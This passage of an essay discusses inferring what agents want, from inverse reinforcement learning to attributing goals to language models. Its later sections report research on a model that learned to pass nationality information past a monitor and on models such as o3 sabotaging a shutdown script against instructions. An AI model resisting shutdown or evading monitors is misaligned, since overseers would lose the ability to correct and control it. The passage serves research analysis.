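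The restriction to behaviour matters more. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only a pair of tens would let Bob win, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. These two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, and her call fits both. But if we could look inside Alice and see that she estimated her chances from the cards and called because they were above 50 percent, we would conclude that she wanted the money.

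So the theorem is no problem for anyone who thinks desires are inner states with a particular causal role, since they already deny that behaviour determines what those states are. Looking inside the agent is also difficult, because we have to know that the quantity in Alice's head that we labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. Neuroscientists might find that one circuit drives Ellen to smoke and another makes her enjoy it, as in Berridge's rats, but they would still have to decide whether the first circuit belongs to her reward function or to her planner.

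Asking Ellen would not help by itself, because all five pairs already predict that she will say she wants to quit. Her statement supports the first pair only if we assume that people usually mean what they say and know what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this "normative" because nobody can deduce them from observations. They compare their result with David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is loose, since what Ellen wants is a fact about her and not a claim about what she ought to do, but in both cases the conclusion requires an extra assumption.

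### Modelling a known weakness

One response is to assume that the agent plans with a particular weakness psychologists have found in people. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, models false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, which makes people abandon their own plans. The paper's program uses Bayes' rule to infer an agent's preferences and biases at the same time.

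Suppose that a cigarette on Thursday is worth 6 to Ellen, that the coughing and regret it causes two days later are worth −15, and that she divides the value of anything t days away by 1 + t.

| | As she sees it on Sunday | As she sees it on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure of the cigarette | 6/5 = 1.2 | 6 |
| Harm two days later | 15/7 = 2.1 | 15/3 = 5 |
| Value of smoking on Thursday | −0.9 | 1 |

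On Sunday she throws the cigarettes away because she would rather not smoke on Thursday, but by Thursday she would rather smoke. If she discounted by the same factor γ for each day of delay, she would compare 6 with 15γ² on both days and reach the same conclusion. An exponential model with fixed rewards therefore has to treat either her Sunday choices or her Thursday choices as random mistakes, although she makes both every week.

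We can also work backwards from Ellen's behaviour to the pleasure, P, and the harm, H. Because she smokes on Thursday, P must be greater than H/3. Because she throws the cigarettes away on Sunday, P/5 must be less than H/7, so P is less than about 0.71H. Given this planner, the harm outweighs the pleasure, and the onlooker can conclude that Ellen would be better off by her own standards if she quit. A softmax model applied only to her Thursdays would lead to the opposite conclusion. If she smoked on 27 Thursdays out of 30 and σ were 1, the model would put the value of smoking 2.2 above that of not smoking, and more Thursdays of the same kind would only make that estimate more certain.

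Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hyperbolic discounter. A "naive" agent does not foresee that she will change her mind, as in their example of someone who walks past a doughnut shop without predicting that she will want to stop once she is close. A "sophisticated" agent foresees this and may take another route. A naive Ellen would go to the pub on Thursday expecting not to smoke, while a sophisticated Ellen might stay at home. An onlooker who assumed that both always do what is best would think that only the naive Ellen likes cigarettes, although both have the same reward function.

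This improves on treating every mistake as noise, and it explains both halves of Ellen's week with a single reward function. However, it works because the researchers chose the planner in advance. Psychologists have described many other biases, and a program that models only one may use it to explain behaviour that has a different cause. The model also does not show that steep discounting is a weakness. Someone could say that Ellen cares more about the present than about the future, and that this is part of what she wants. Calling it a bias means judging that her Sunday view of the cigarette is closer to right than her Thursday view.

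### Learning the biases from data

In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing the biases by hand. They trained a neural network to imitate the planner of a simulated agent with a systematic bias, and used it to infer the agent's reward function. No amount of data can separate the planner from the reward function without further assumptions, so they tried two different assumptions. In one version, they trained the network on the agent's behaviour in tasks with known rewards, then used the learned planner to infer rewards in other tasks. In the other, they began with a near-rational planner and adjusted it to fit the agent's behaviour.

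For Ellen, the known tasks might be choices between sums of money. If she takes $6 today over $15 in two days, but prefers $15 in six days to $6 in four, a program could learn that she discounts hyperbolically without being programmed to look for this. It could then assume that she discounts cigarettes in the same way and infer the same limits on P. That may be false, because a person can be patient about money and impatient about nicotine. To learn a separate planner for nicotine, the program would need some nicotine choices for which what she wanted was already known.

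Shah and colleagues found that a learned planner could lead to better inferences than a wrong assumption about the agent's bias. But the neural network only approximated a planner, and the resulting errors were much larger than the gain. They concluded that, for now, researchers would have to combine learning with what they already know about human biases. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also describe the practical challenges of this approach as significant. Better networks might remove the approximation errors, but the approach would still need known rewards or a nearly rational starting point.

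### Watching someone who is still learning

People also do things they do not want because they have not yet learned what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several film genres before discovering that she likes thrillers. In the paper's model, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. An observer sees the actions but not the rewards, and must estimate the reward function after each step.

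In the first case, the learner is assumed only to have "no regret", which means that her average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero over time. An observer can then learn the best action by a very simple rule, which is to assume at each step that the learner's previous action was the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner has lost at most f(T) in total after T choices, an observer who follows this rule will have lost at most 1 + f(T). If there are several states and the observer copies the learner's last action in each, the limit is the number of states plus f(T).

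But no observer can learn how much the learner values the other actions. Suppose there are two actions and she always takes the first. She has no regret if the rewards are 1 and 0, and none if both are 0.5. The straight-line distance between (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) is about 0.71, so any sequence of estimates must be wrong by at least 0.35 per step, on average, for one of the two reward functions. The total error is at least 35 after 100 steps and grows in proportion to the number of steps. The learner in this proof never learns anything, so the difficulty is the familiar one that perfect choices show only which action is best.

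In their other model, the learner also follows the softmax rule, but she uses her current estimates of the rewards, which gradually become accurate. Her less frequent choices then carry information about the rewards. Suppose Ellen has quit smoking, and each morning she chooses between nicotine gum and a patch. Gum is worth 2.2 more to her and σ is 1, so she will choose gum 90 percent of the time once she knows this. For the first 20 days she has no idea and chooses evenly. The observer estimates the difference by taking the logarithm of the ratio of her gum choices to her patch choices so far. After 100 days she will have chosen gum about 82 times, and the estimate is log(82/18), or 1.5. After 1,000 days it is log(892/108), or 2.1, because the first 20 days are a smaller share of the total.

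Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error of such estimates. If the learner's total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, then so does the observer's, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the average error tends to zero. The bound is weak when the learner hardly ever takes some action, and it covers rewards only up to a constant. They conjecture that an observer could match the learner's choice probabilities with a similar total error however rarely she takes some actions.

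These guarantees help with gum and patches but not with the original question about Ellen. If she has smoked every Thursday for twenty years, an observer who assumes that she has no regret must conclude that smoking is best for her. People who believe she wants to quit think her smoking is a mistake that practice has not corrected and may have made worse, but the no-regret assumption rules out that explanation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their softmax learner does not represent the limits of human rationality either, since the learner must eventually estimate every reward perfectly.

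### How wrong the behavioural model can be

Nobody expects a behavioural model to be exactly right, so it matters how accurate it has to be. Skalse and Abate study a program that assumes a model f when a different rule g produces the agent's policy. They call f robust to g if three conditions hold.

- Whenever the program sees a policy that g produced, every reward function it could infer is equivalent to the true one.
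- The same is true when f itself produced the policy.
- g never produces a policy that would be impossible under f.

Two reward functions may count as equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order or, less strictly, if they have the same best policies.

One of their theorems concerns the softmax rule used in Bayesian IRL. Fix the environment and the discount factor. For any positive number σ, let b_σ be the model that turns each reward function R into the policy that this rule gives with noise σ. Let g be any rule other than b_σ that turns reward functions into policies. Then b_σ is robust to g, with equivalence meaning the same ranking of policies, if and only if there is a function ψ that assigns a positive number to every reward function, such that for every R

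g(R) = b_ψ(R)(R).

The program tolerates errors only about how noisy the agent is, though the noise may depend on what the agent wants. If Ellen smokes on 90 percent of Thursdays, a program that sets the noise σ to 1 infers that smoking is worth 2.2 more to her than not smoking, and one that sets σ to 2 infers 4.4, but both rank smoking higher. Maximum causal entropy IRL likewise tolerates only errors about the amount of noise.

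The softmax model is robust to more departures from its assumptions if we only want to know the best policy. It then works for any agent that, in each state, sometimes takes every action and whose most frequent actions are exactly the best ones. Someone who wants to quit and lapses on two Thursdays out of ten meets this condition. Ellen does not meet it if she wants to quit, because she lapses far more often than she abstains. So the model can handle occasional lapses, but it leads to the wrong answer in just the cases that make people ask whether a smoker wants to smoke. A model that assumes the agent always acts optimally is not robust to any error.

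Even tiny errors about the discount factor or the environment are more serious. In the example of the job with a signing bonus, shaping hid the difference between the two agents only at a discount factor of 0.5. If the potential of having the job were 300 instead of 3, the agent who wanted the bonus would behave at a discount factor of 0.51 as if the job were worth −2 rather than 1. An onlooker who is wrong about the discount factor by 0.01 could therefore infer a reward function with the opposite best policy. Skalse and Abate proved that nearly all the usual models have this weakness, because they cannot distinguish reward functions that differ by shaping.

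Small differences in behaviour can also reflect opposite desires. Suppose one person slightly likes smoking and another slightly dislikes it, but both choose almost at random, so one smokes on 50.5 percent of days and the other on 49.5 percent. None of the three standard models is robust to such small changes in behaviour in general.

These theorems require a guarantee that holds for every possible reward function, including ones that nobody is likely to have. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan (2022) showed that, in the worst case, a very small bias in someone's behaviour, chosen by an adversary, can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward function. They also looked at more typical cases and found conditions under which this error is at most proportional to the error in the behavioural model. Their experiments with simulated and human data support this more hopeful result.

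Skalse and Abate criticise the work of Hong and colleagues on three grounds. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also rely on a condition called strong log-concavity without showing when to expect it to hold. Finally, they measure error by the straight-line distance between reward functions, which can be misleading. For example, rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for smoking are very close but favour opposite actions, while rewards of 1 and 100 are far apart but favour the same one.

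The criticisms weaken the guarantee but do not show that typical errors are large. Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2021) tested many biases from the psychological literature and found that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward function, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Work on better models is therefore worthwhile, even though using one doesn't guarantee a nearly correct result. A program's designers also need to know which options the person had. If the program assumes that the shop by the pub sells nicotine gum when it doesn't, it will overestimate the person's preference for cigarettes. Rachel Freedman and colleagues (2020) found that such errors are sometimes catastrophic.

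### Charity towards a smoker

The assumptions behind these methods resemble the principles that philosophers proposed for interpreting people. A program that treats Ellen as approximately rational follows something like Lewis's constraint of rationalization. A program with a built-in model of temptation is closer to Grandy's principle of humanity, since it attributes to her the kind of mistake that its designers would make. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share some further assumptions, because they often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, and behaviour and simplicity cannot explain this agreement.

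But the principle of charity does not justify the most common assumption in IRL programs, that an agent mostly acts well in the situations observed. Davidson's argument for charity concerns a person's attitudes as a whole. Ellen can be sensible about buses, money and her friends, and still act against her own wishes nearly every time she is near a cigarette. An interpreter who knows her well can use the rest of her life to make sense of what she does on Thursdays. A program that has data only from her Thursdays, and assumes that she mostly acts well then, relies on a much stronger principle than Davidson's.

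The two also differ in what happens when the principle doesn't settle the question. Lewis could say that there may be no fact about which interpretation of his compulsive thief is correct. Ellen's assistant still has to hide the cigarettes or leave them where they are. If it concludes that she is irrational, it also gains a reason to overrule her. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine whose only goal was to satisfy a person's reward function would take control away from her whenever she pursued it badly. Their definitions can also describe the opposite abuse, in which an advertiser pushes people into buying cigarettes and a program then infers from the sales that the buyers wanted them.

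Finally, a behavioural model can be misspecified only if there is a correct one. Skalse and Abate assume that the agent has a true reward function, which the program may fail to find. This fits the view that a desire is an inner state and charity is only a guide to finding it. If charity is instead part of what makes it true that Ellen wants to quit, an attribution that perfectly satisfies the principle of charity cannot be wrong, and if the designers made a mistake, it was to write down the wrong principle.

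They could try to learn the right principle by asking people about many smokers like Ellen and training a program to predict the answers. The program might learn that most people regard her Thursdays as lapses. To conclude from this that she wants to quit, they would also have to assume that most people are right about her.

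## Attributing goals to language models

It is unclear whether a language model wants anything at all, whereas people who disagree about what Ellen wants agree that she wants something. A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a text will continue, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. It can write "I want to help you" because people often write such things, so the sentence is weak evidence of a desire. But companies now use language models as agents that write software and carry out long computer tasks, so anyone who relies on such an agent has reason to ask what goals, if any, it is pursuing.

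### A party in Smallville

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some systems built around language models already have beliefs and desires. Their main example is the "language agent", in which ordinary software stores observations, goals and plans as text and repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled a simulated town called Smallville with such agents. Each agent started with a written backstory. The software stored a description of each thing the agent encountered, and the language model rated these memories for importance, drew general conclusions from them and wrote a plan for the day.

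One agent's backstory gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what they would like to do at the party and used their answers. Whether it wanted a party depends on what a desire is, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go through the main theories.

| What a desire is | Whether the agent wants the party |
|---|---|
| A disposition to do what would bring something about if one's beliefs were true | Yes, as its invitations and questions show |
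| A state that a good interpretation of behaviour attributes | Yes, since little else connects its many conversations |
| An inner representation that causes action | Yes, because a sentence about the party in its memory helps to cause what it does |
| Whatever fills the role in Lewis's platitudes | Yes, because the programmers designed the stored goals to work that way |
| A state with the role that psychologists find in human beings | Perhaps not, since the software is so unlike a human mind |
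| A disposition to feel pleasure | Not unless it can be conscious |

On Arpaly and Schroeder's reward theory, the agent probably does not want the party either, because its language model does not learn from reward while the agent is running.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject theories on which desire requires feeling. They argue that if aliens landed on Earth, we could know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while still being unsure whether they were conscious. This is a fair point about desire in general, but it is less helpful for a program that learned from human writing, because the aliens would not have come to act like us by imitating us.

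Another objection is that if the agents in Smallville have desires, some fictional characters should have them too. Suppose a novelist gives her characters detailed beliefs and desires and decides what each will do by working out what someone with those attitudes would do. The imagined desires seem to play the same role in her story as the stored goals do in Smallville, but nobody thinks her characters really want anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we explain each of a marionette's movements, however lifelike, by what the puppeteer thinks about that movement. They suggest that nothing controlled in this way has desires of its own. This condition excludes the novelist's characters. It also excludes companies, since when Microsoft sues Google, some lawyer files the papers because of what she believes about Microsoft's actions.

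The condition may also exclude the party planner. The software prompts the language model to predict what an agent with this backstory would do next, much as the novelist asks herself what her character would do. If the language model has beliefs about the party planner, the party planner looks like its marionette. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can avoid this conclusion by denying that the language model has such beliefs, but several of the theories in their table make this difficult.

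Even if they are right, their argument covers an agent whose goal is written in a file that anyone can read. They doubt that a language model on its own has stable enough desires to count as an agent. Developers, however, worry most about unwritten goals that a model may have acquired in training, which someone would have to infer.

### Neither a belief nor a desire to start from

If we know either what a person believes or what they want, we can often work out the other from how they act. Tennis players want to win, so their serves are evidence of what they believe about their chances. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that we don't know a language model's beliefs or goals well enough to do this. They add that, for current models, there may be no way to settle what those beliefs and goals are.

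Strategic deception here means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve something. Researchers want a detector that finds it in a model's internal states. To test the detector, they need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive. A false statement qualifies only if the model believes it is false and makes it because of the effect it will have on the listener.

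A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to convince its owner that it needs to go out, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If the owner is clearly sceptical and the dog keeps whining in the same way, the second explanation is more likely. Smith and colleagues find the same ambiguity in a model that Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model read each summary and decided whether to grant the loan. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically. It may have planned to get information past the monitor, or it may have developed a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the reflex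 is more likely in such a narrow task, but they say that settling the question would require further investigation.

Researchers often get a model to deceive by placing it in a fictional scenario, where it may be playing a part without intending anyone to believe what it says. A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true, so the model may be sincere even when it contradicts what it said in another conversation. Smith and colleagues recommend altering the scenario in small ways and watching how the behaviour changes, much as an onlooker could learn about the student by swapping the food trucks. But the onlooker knew what the student would believe after the swap, whereas it is often unclear how a new sentence in a prompt affects a model's beliefs.

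### How far an agent's behaviour predicts its next decision

Even if we knew exactly what an AI system was pursuing, we might not be able to predict what it would do next. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an observer could predict about such a system in a new environment, under three main assumptions.

1. The system is "grounded", which means that it has correct beliefs about what each of its decisions would lead to in the original environment.
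2. It makes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its own model of the world.
3. The observer can see how much utility it gets, on a scale from 0 to 1, as well as its decisions and their circumstances.

In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, and gets a utility of 1 for a healthy patient and 0 for an ill one. Blood pressure also affects the illness. In 40 percent of patients, blood pressure lies in a certain range, and for these patients A always works and B works half the time. A hospital wants to use the system for patients who all take a second drug, which puts their blood pressure in that range.

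The observer can't be sure that the system will choose A. She has seen how the treatments work only for people whose blood pressure was in the range anyway. The other 60 percent might respond differently once a drug has changed their blood pressure, and nothing the system has done shows what it believes about them. If it believes that B would work for all of them and A for none, it expects A to help 40 percent of patients and B to help 80 percent, so it will choose B. If it believes the reverse, it expects A to help everyone and B only 20 percent.

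The general result compares the worst case for one decision with the best case for another. Let z be the value that the new environment imposes, such as blood pressure in the range. Let P_d(z) be the probability that z occurred anyway when the system made decision d, and let E_d[Y given z] be the average utility in those cases. If the system knows nothing further about the individual case, the observer can rule out a decision d* exactly when some other decision d satisfies

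P_d(z) × E_d[Y given z] > P_d*(z) × E_d*[Y given z] + 1 − P_d*(z).

The left side is the least the system could expect from d, and the right side is the most it could expect from d*. With A as d and B as d*, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.8, so the observer can't rule out B. If 90 percent of the original patients had been in the range, the two sides would have been 0.9 and 0.55, and she could have ruled it out. When no decision d satisfies the inequality, there are always two models of the world that fit everything the system did, and d* is best in only one of them.

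Watching the system in several environments tightens the bound, as it does for reward functions. But if the hospital tells the system only that patients' blood pressure will follow a different pattern, without saying which, the observer can't rule out any decision, however long she has watched. Bellot and colleagues also show that she can never conclude from behaviour alone that a system considers its decisions unfair, if a fair decision is one whose expected utility would be the same had the person belonged to another group.

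All this assumes that the observer knows what the system is pursuing. The medical AI may instead have formed its own idea of health, which only partly matches the test result that its developers recorded. In the original example, the system might expect A to be worse than B by as much as 0.4. That limit rises to 0.64 if its idea of health agrees with at least 90 percent of the healthy test results. If nothing connects the two, the limit is 1, the whole length of the scale, and the observer learns nothing from the behaviour.

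These bounds allow for every model of the world that fits the data, however strange. Someone with good reason to think the strange models unlikely could predict much more, but she would be relying on a principle of interpretation, as we do when we deny that Karl believes in a void beyond the hills. The bounds also depend on strong assumptions. One of them, grounding, is plausible for a system that learned by trial and error in the environment where we watch it, but less plausible for a language model, which learns largely from text and often misjudges what its actions will do. Bellot and colleagues show how to relax each assumption, though the predictions become weaker.

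### Rankings that do not motivate

Many researchers have nevertheless tried to measure what language models prefer. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to the answers. They used a method that the psychologist Louis Thurstone devised in the 1920s, in which the utility of each outcome varies a little from one choice to the next. If outcome x has average utility μₓ and variance σₓ², and likewise for y, then

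Pr(x rather than y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the share of a normal curve that lies below a given point. If x has an average utility 1 higher than y and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found that the choices fitted such functions well, especially in larger models. Some of the rankings were ones that no developer would have intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

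A utility function can fit consistent choices whatever produced them, as Afriat's theorem showed for shoppers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, therefore tested whether these rankings motivate models to do anything else. They first repeated the measurement with seven models and four kinds of outcome: saving people of a given religion, saving people of a given nationality, saving animals of a given species, and political policies. The 28 fitted rankings correctly predicted an average of 94 percent of held-out choices, and none predicted fewer than 88 percent.

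Zhou and Ackerman then asked each model to write an essay, a summary of a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt, and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared the two pieces without knowing which was which. If the models cared about the outcomes they ranked highly, they should have written better when those outcomes were at stake.

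| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome or a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a serious effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% |

The first figure comes from 8,400 pairs and is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect of the model's own ranking, but 25 showed an effect of the appeal for effort. The models could therefore write better than they did, and the judges could detect the difference.

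This is strong evidence that the rankings do not act as a general motive, as a desire to save lives might in a person. The rankings might still influence behaviour. Most of the low-ranked outcomes also involved saving lives, so a model that cared about lives might have tried equally hard in both versions. A model might also treat the sponsor's promise as make-believe, or care about an outcome only when it can bring that outcome about by choosing it. The effect of harmful causes shows that a prize's purpose can affect the writing, but developers' training against harmful requests would explain this without any ranking. For now, the fitted utilities are best regarded as a revealed preference, an accurate summary of how the models choose between descriptions of outcomes.

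### Generous in surveys and selfish in games

A ranking that predicts choices in one kind of task might fail in another because the preferences differ, or because the model makes different mistakes. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tried to estimate preferences and mistakes together. They studied three models that anyone can download: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played three games with a scripted partner whose strategy the prompt explained.

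- In the public goods game, each token a player contributes returns less than one token to that player but more than one to the two players together.
- In the collective-risk game, both players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contributions fall short of a threshold.
- In the common-pool game, the players draw on a shared stock that can collapse.

A game lasts up to five rounds, and in each round the model chooses a number from 0 to 10. Its choices also have an environmental effect, which the prompt reports separately from the money. Leaving out a fixed scale, the researchers assumed that the model values an outcome at

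U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE,

where X is the model's own earnings, Y its partner's earnings and E the environmental result. The weights m, q and e measure how much it cares about money, equality and the environment, and their sizes add up to 1. The number a is the share of its concern for money that goes to its partner. It is 0 for an entirely selfish player and 0.5 for one that values both players' earnings equally.

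The behavioural model is a softmax rule with several further weaknesses. The player may discount later rounds or tend to repeat its last move. On some turns it may also look only one round ahead, or choose at random:

Pr(move) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω) p_far + ω p_near] + ε/11.

Here p_far is the probability of the move if the player plans to the end of the game, p_near the probability if it considers only the present round, ω the chance that it plans in this short-sighted way, and ε the chance of a random move. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, U is the reward function and the rest is the planner. A small contribution may come from the reward function, if the player does not care about its partner, or from the planner, if the player does not see that contributing now will pay off later. The researchers used Bayes' rule to estimate both together, starting from a prior that favoured nearly rational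 play.

Abels and colleagues compared these results with those from 15 tests of the kind economists and psychologists use, ten established and five new. In each test the model makes separate choices, such as how to divide money with another person or whether to pay to cancel carbon emission permits. All three models appeared generous in the tests, valuing their partner's money about as much as their own and putting a high weight on the environment. But in the games, a was close to 0 for every model, and the environmental weights were much lower. Abels and colleagues also used the estimates from the tests to predict moves in the last round of each game, when there is nothing left to plan for. The models still earned more for themselves than predicted, so poor planning can't fully explain the difference.

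The tests and the games both record choices, and nobody paid the models in either setting. The games are therefore not clearly better evidence of what the models want than the tests, in which they seemed generous. The word "game" and the scoring rules may have suggested that the aim was to win. Abels and colleagues used only one wording for each game, so they could not check this.

They found more stability when they told the models what to value, using 24 descriptions of characters, such as one who cares only about the environment. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games and at 0.83 in the tests. The match was uneven, however. Models playing the pure environmentalist had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game but only 0.42 in the common-pool game. Weights fitted to one game also predicted moves in another,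 generally at least as accurately as assuming that the model would pursue its instructions perfectly.

Success in a new game is better evidence of a cause than a good fit to the old one, just as Google's rewards were more convincing because they helped with new trips. But the transfer results cover only models that were playing a character, and we already know one cause common to both games, the character description in the prompt. So the experiment shows that the method can partly recover goals written into a prompt. It is much weaker evidence that a model without such a prompt has lasting goals of its own. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates do not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making, as we should expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

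### Looking inside the model

That theorem applies only to behaviour, and a language model is in some ways easier to examine than a brain. Researchers can record every number the network computes, change some of them and run it again. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this access in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* to look for beliefs and preferences in OpenAI's model gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a small maze, a grid of text characters in which it had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model saw the whole grid at each step and wrote out its reasoning before it moved.

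Arghal and colleagues had tested the same model in similar mazes and found that keys attracted it even when they had no use. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. When two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67 percent of the time. This could be because the model wants keys, because it wrongly believes it will need them, or because the letter K distracts it. Arghal and colleagues also warn that an agent that fails to reach a goal may have the goal but lack the ability to reach it. Their agent chose worse moves as the mazes became larger and had more walls, though its task stayed the same.

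Okcu and colleagues hoped to separate such explanations by estimating the model's beliefs and values independently of each other. For beliefs they used probes, small programs that learn to predict something about the maze, such as the model's position or whether it has the key, from the numbers inside the network. For values they used a simple form of IRL, which assigns a value g(s) to each state and assumes that the model tends to move to the most valuable neighbouring state. They then calculated what they call the belief-action gap:

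gap = (highest expected value of g after any move) − (expected value of g after the actual move).

The expectations use the probes' estimate of where the model takes itself to be. Suppose the probes assign probability 0.7 to one square and 0.3 to another. Moving up leads to a state worth 3 from the first square and 1 from the second, while moving right leads to states worth 1 and 2. The expected values are 2.4 for moving up and 1.3 for moving right, so if the model moves right, the gap is 1.1.

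Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move before reasoning and 0.268 when it moved afterwards. Better knowledge of the maze does not seem to explain the improvement. The probes found the model's exact position in 13 percent of unfamiliar states after it had reasoned, compared with 35 percent before. In three cases the model correctly answered that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

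Okcu and colleagues estimated the model's preferences from its moves, so a large gap may mean either that the model acted against its preferences, somewhat like Ellen on Thursdays, or that the estimate was wrong. The second possibility is serious because the estimated values predicted only 29 percent of held-back moves before reasoning and 45 percent afterwards, while guessing among four directions would get 25 percent right. Okcu and colleagues themselves say that their method does not recover the model's true values.

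A related weakness of probes is that they can show that information is present in the network without showing that the network uses it. To test for causes, Okcu and colleagues replaced the model's written reasoning with reasoning from a different decision. The model then gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move matching the borrowed reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to its original move. They also edited the network's internal numbers at a point from which a probe could predict fairly well how decided the model was. Pushing these numbers in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 percent of cases, no more often than a random push did. Replacing the numbers with those from another decision worked in at most 21 percent of cases.

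The written reasoning influenced the model's moves, but most of the internal edits had little effect. Okcu and colleagues point out that other edits might work better. They were also trying to change which move the model chose, and did not test whether changing the values estimated by IRL would change its behaviour. That test would give more direct evidence of whether those values cause the model's behaviour or only summarise it.

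Looking inside a model can settle some questions that its behaviour leaves open. If a probe finds no trace of a wall in the network, the model probably did not walk into it on purpose. But a probe has to be trained on labelled examples. Labelling a model's position in a maze is easy, because the researchers know where it is. To train a probe for what a model wants, they would need examples of models whose desires they already knew. They could train models to have particular goals, but Smith and colleagues argue that the motives of such models are about as hard to establish as those of any others. Internal evidence therefore narrows the possible explanations, but it relies on labels that are themselves partly uncertain.

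### Models that blocked a shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation that studies risks from AI, reported an experiment in which several models interfered with a shutdown. The models had to solve simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, they received a message that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 altered the shutdown program or otherwise stopped it from working in 7 of 100 runs, although the prompt included an instruction to allow the shutdown.

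The models may have interfered with the shutdown because they wanted to survive, as many people thought, or because they wanted to finish their work. The prompt had also told them to solve the problems, which they couldn't do if they were shut down. A model that took this to be the more important instruction would have had a reason to interfere even if it had no desire to survive.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They read the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that it treated the shutdown mainly as an obstacle to finishing the task. They then rewrote the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over completing the problems. Gemini stopped interfering, and so did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The new wording made the instructions clearer but the shutdown no less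 final, so it should not have completely ended interference caused by a strong desire to survive. This is good evidence that these models had misjudged what the user wanted, though they might also have had a weak desire to survive that gave way to a clear order.

Palisade replied later that year with a larger study. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* reported that some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered even when explicitly told not to, in some conditions in up to 97 percent of runs. The rate depended on how clear and emphatic the instruction was, where in the prompt it appeared, and whether the prompt suggested that the model's own survival was at stake. These results make it hard to attribute every case to ambiguous wording. But a model can understand an instruction and still disobey it to finish the task, and the paper itself describes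 the models as interfering in order to complete a simple task.

An experimenter could distinguish a desire to finish the task from a desire to survive by arranging situations in which the two desires lead to different actions.

| Change to the experiment | A model that wants to finish the problems | A model that wants to keep running |
|---|---|---|
| The shutdown comes after the last problem | Allows it | Blocks it |
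| Another program will solve the remaining problems | Probably allows it | Blocks it |
| The computer stays on, but someone is about to delete the remaining problems | Tries to save them | Has no reason to interfere |

These predictions assume that the model understands each situation and believes what the prompt says about it. A model that blocked the shutdown in the first two cases might be imitating the many stories in which machines refuse to be switched off. Someone who thinks a desire is a disposition to act could still say that the model wanted to keep running, if it did so reliably and not only when a prompt evoked such stories. A functionalist would also ask whether the state that led the model to block the shutdown affected what it noticed and learned, and how it planned, when nobody had mentioned a shutdown.
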